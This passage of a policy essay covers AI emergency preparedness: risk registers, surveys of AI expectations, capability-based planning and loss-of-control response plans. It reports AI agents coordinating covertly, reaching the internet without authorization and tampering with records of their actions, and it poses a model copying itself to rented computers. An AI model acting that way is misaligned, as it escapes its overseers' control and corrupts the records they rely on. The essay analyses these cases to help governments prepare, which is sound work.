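Strict entry rules are defensible, because a register that included every alarming idea would be too long to use. An entry also does not guarantee good preparation. Pandemic influenza topped the British register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not account for spread by people without symptoms, which happened with Covid-19. Britain also built one of the world's leading AI testing bodies while its assessment had these limits. The exclusion seems to have harmed emergency planning more than research. Mengesha and colleagues found that the British government had not named a body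 to work out, across departments, what the government would need to be able to do in an AI crisis.

### Measuring an optimism culture

In August 2026 Anthropic polled its own staff, and the polling firm Morning Consult asked American adults mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reported the main results. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the full report, adds the average share of work and the growth rates, which come from putting each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model.

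| | Anthropic staff | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| Think that AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | Over half | 5% of workers |
| Average share of their working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 75% | 28% among workers |
| Say that AI cuts a suitable task to a quarter of the time or less | 59% | 26% of those who use AI at work |
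| Median economic growth in 2030 implied by their answers | 17.1% | 5.4% |

The two groups were sampled differently. Anthropic collected 1,334 answers across all its departments and did not weight them. The 10,980 members of the public came from an opt-in online panel, and Morning Consult weighted their answers to match the population. They could also answer "don't know", which 12 to 21 percent did depending on the question, and the analysis excluded those answers. When Morning Consult repeated the survey in September, the public's figure for a Nobel-level discovery rose from 39 to 44 percent. None of this comes close to explaining a gap of about fifty points.

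The difference between the staff and outside experts may reflect how AGI is defined rather than optimism. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of both groups that the Forecasting Research Institute ran between April 20 and May 11. Its definition of AGI was demanding: a commercially available system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047.

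The experts also gave a one-in-four chance that AGI would arrive by 2039, again assuming that it arrived this century. Multiplying the medians gives very roughly a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050.

Anthropic's staff answered a question about an easier milestone than AGI. A Nobel-level discovery takes one success in one field, while AGI under this definition has to beat good professionals at almost everything, so someone could reasonably expect the discovery by 2030 and AGI in 2050.

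The outside panel is also an unreliable standard, because AI had nearly reached the panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 before the survey closed. The institute asked for the length of the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI would complete 80 percent of the time by then. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. The best figure when the survey began was an hour and a half. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

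The gap therefore measures how far the two groups' beliefs differ, not how wrong the staff are, and experience may explain much of it. Both groups had similar views of what AI could already do. But *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. People who work this way have good reason to expect rapid progress, though they also see AI in the kind of company where it works best. The study also found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

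A culture of optimism includes faith in a company's products as well as its methods. According to Park, the survey covered what AI will be able to do, how widely people will adopt it, how independently it will work, how much time it will save and whether displaced workers will find new jobs. Answers on these topics don't show whether staff think Anthropic's models will do more good than harm. Staff were hardly complacent about jobs, since those who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. The same was true among the public.

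AI developers' belief in their methods has mostly proved right since GPT-3, but their belief in their products should worry outsiders. A developer could measure its staff's belief in its products by asking them each year for the odds of specific harms, such as one of its agents breaking into an outside system within twelve months, then publishing the answers and scoring them afterwards. If staff repeatedly forecast model capabilities well but greatly underestimated the odds of harm, that would be strong evidence of an optimism culture.

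### Planning without choosing a forecast

Defense planners have long avoided betting on a single future by asking which abilities would be useful in many different ones. Mengesha and colleagues adapted this approach, called capability-based planning, to AI emergencies. One of their scenarios of the future has an unreleased model copy itself to rented cloud computers. A government doesn't need to know how likely that is to ask who would detect it, which agency would take charge and what legal power could shut the computers down. The method has six steps:

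1. Choose the kinds of crisis. The pilot used four: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats.
2. Choose three two-way distinctions for each kind. For cyber threats these were whether anyone intended the outcome, whether few or many people had access to the capability, and whether the AI acted without human approval. Three distinctions give 2³ = 8 combinations, and planners look for a scenario to fit each.
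3. List what a government might have to do, pairing an action with a target, such as containing a model's deployment. The full list has 65 of these capabilities.
4. Judge each capability in each scenario. Planners ask whether it is relevant, whether a competent government could manage it without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. They then rate its effectiveness and its harmful side effects from 1 to 3.
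5. Pick a decision rule and rank the capabilities by it.
6. Repeat the exercise when events reach signposts agreed in advance.

One decision rule, called "no-regret", gives each capability the score

score = scenarios where it is relevant, with effectiveness of at least 2 and side effects of at most 2 ÷ all scenarios

A capability that passes in 14 of 28 scenarios scores 0.5. The method counts every scenario equally, regardless of its likelihood, and so avoids a dispute in which estimates differ a thousandfold.

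In the pilot, most rules ranked the capabilities in nearly the same order, with mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries at or near the top. Under a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis outright, mobilizing institutions fell to 0.04 and containing a model's deployment rose to 0.32, the highest score. If the agreement among the other rules holds up, a government could start on coordination before deciding how much risk it will accept. The easiest step is to name a lead institution for each kind of crisis now.

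Loss-of-control scenarios looked hardest to handle. Some required 12 of the 13 capabilities that the researchers had rated, and none of the 12 had a substitute. If a government had an independent 90 percent chance of having each one ready, it would have all 12 only 28 percent of the time. Governments also had more trouble improvising in these scenarios than in biological or cyber ones, where existing institutions could handle part of the response.

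These results are illustrations, as Mengesha and colleagues say. They rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, none more than twice, and did the rating themselves instead of asking a panel of experts. Where several scenarios fitted one combination, they preferred the more severe, which makes governments look less prepared. Because the method doesn't use probabilities, the mix of scenarios determines the ranking. American emergency planners had this problem in the 2000s, when 12 of their 15 national scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities.

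The no-regret rule also doesn't account for price. A capability gets the best rating for side effects if its only downsides are financial and operational, so an extremely expensive one could rank first. The ranking is useful for drawing up a shortlist, but each item's expected benefit still has to justify its cost.

### Emergency plans for loss of control

Other researchers have written plans for a single kind of crisis. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) builds on earlier plans from RAND, the testing organization Apollo Research and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. It covers cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. If it is impossible, a response plan is no use, and the only protection is to have made infrastructure harder to seize beforehand.

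For the recoverable cases, Gruetzemacher recommends different measures depending on whether an AI system is resisting. Accidents, such as many agents interacting too fast for people to follow, call for circuit-breakers, which are automatic stops that are quick to reset, like trading halts on a stock exchange. A system that is deliberately working against people could adapt to an automatic stop, so officials would escalate in steps, from closer monitoring to cutting off networks and computing power and, in the worst case, shutting down the power grid. After containing the system, they must remove it before relaxing any measure, or it may start again.

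The July break-in at Hugging Face, though well short of this definition of lost control, suggests that the distinction may be hard to apply. Chan and colleagues describe about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation but coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorization and tried to tamper with records of their actions. Unplanned coordination is one of Gruetzemacher's examples of an accident, while tampering with records looks like resistance. Officials in the middle of a larger incident might not know which set of measures to use.

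Unlike capability-based planning, a plan of this kind sets out what officials should do and in what order. But a government could prepare thoroughly for loss of control and still have little it could use in a biological attack. The two approaches overlap in the worst cases. In the pilot, the only capabilities needed solely for existential scenarios were ways to contain computing power, models, their deployment and infrastructure. Officials following the emergency plan would cut off much the same things.

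Neither the pilot nor Gruetzemacher's plan specifies when a government should act. The pilot sets no triggers, and Gruetzemacher leaves out how to detect an incident and verify that it is real. That second gap is serious because the plan ends with turning off the electricity, and doing that on a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe. Circuit-breakers are a better place to start, because a mistaken hour-long stop does limited damage.

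### Why the list could be wrong

The table rests on perhaps two dozen episodes, many of them involving the same two companies and the same government. With so few episodes, a feature that predicts nothing can seem predictive by chance. Suppose ten features predict nothing, and each matches the verdict in a given episode half the time. The chance that a particular feature matches the verdict in at least five of six episodes is 7 in 64, or about 11 percent. If the features are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten does so is about 69 percent.

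Anyone who fills in such a table also knows how each episode ended. HH looks like a case of ignored dissent partly because the testers turned out to be right. If users had liked the update, the same decision would look like a sensible choice to trust good data over a vague feeling. Recording an institution's features before the next surprise would avoid this problem.

The features also tend to occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. In April 2025 OpenAI had strong rivals, no outside enforcer and a review process that gave its testers' doubts little weight, and any of these could explain the release of HH. The financial regulators who responded to Mythos within a day had specialists and legal powers, and they faced a familiar danger. Comparing one institution at two dates helps a little. OpenAI still faced intense competition when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so competition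 alone can't determine what a developer does. But by then OpenAI had also been through the Hugging Face incident and adopted an alignment test that could block a model. There is no way to tell which of these mattered more.

### Predictions for the next surprise

The table supports four predictions about the next capability jump or AI incident that a leading developer or government says it did not expect. The odds are rough judgments.

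- **Existing specialists will act first (75 percent).** A government body that already oversees the affected field, such as a bank regulator or a codebreaking agency, will take the first public step. An earlier step by a body created for AI, such as CAISI or the Super Intelligence Force, would refute this.
- **Voluntary pauses will be short (85 percent).** No leading developer will stop training its main models for more than three months unless a government orders it to.
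- **Outsiders will report unlisted harms first (65 percent).** If the developer has published no threshold for the kind of harm involved, users, journalists or victims will report it before the company does.
- **Washington will act quickly and without penalties (70 percent).** If there is a visible incident, the US government will announce a new measure within 60 days, and the measure will state no penalty for developers.

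If all four predictions get tested, the odds are right, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that all four come true is only 29 percent, so one failure would be unremarkable. The chance of three or more failures is about 5 percent, so that many would be a good reason to reject the table.
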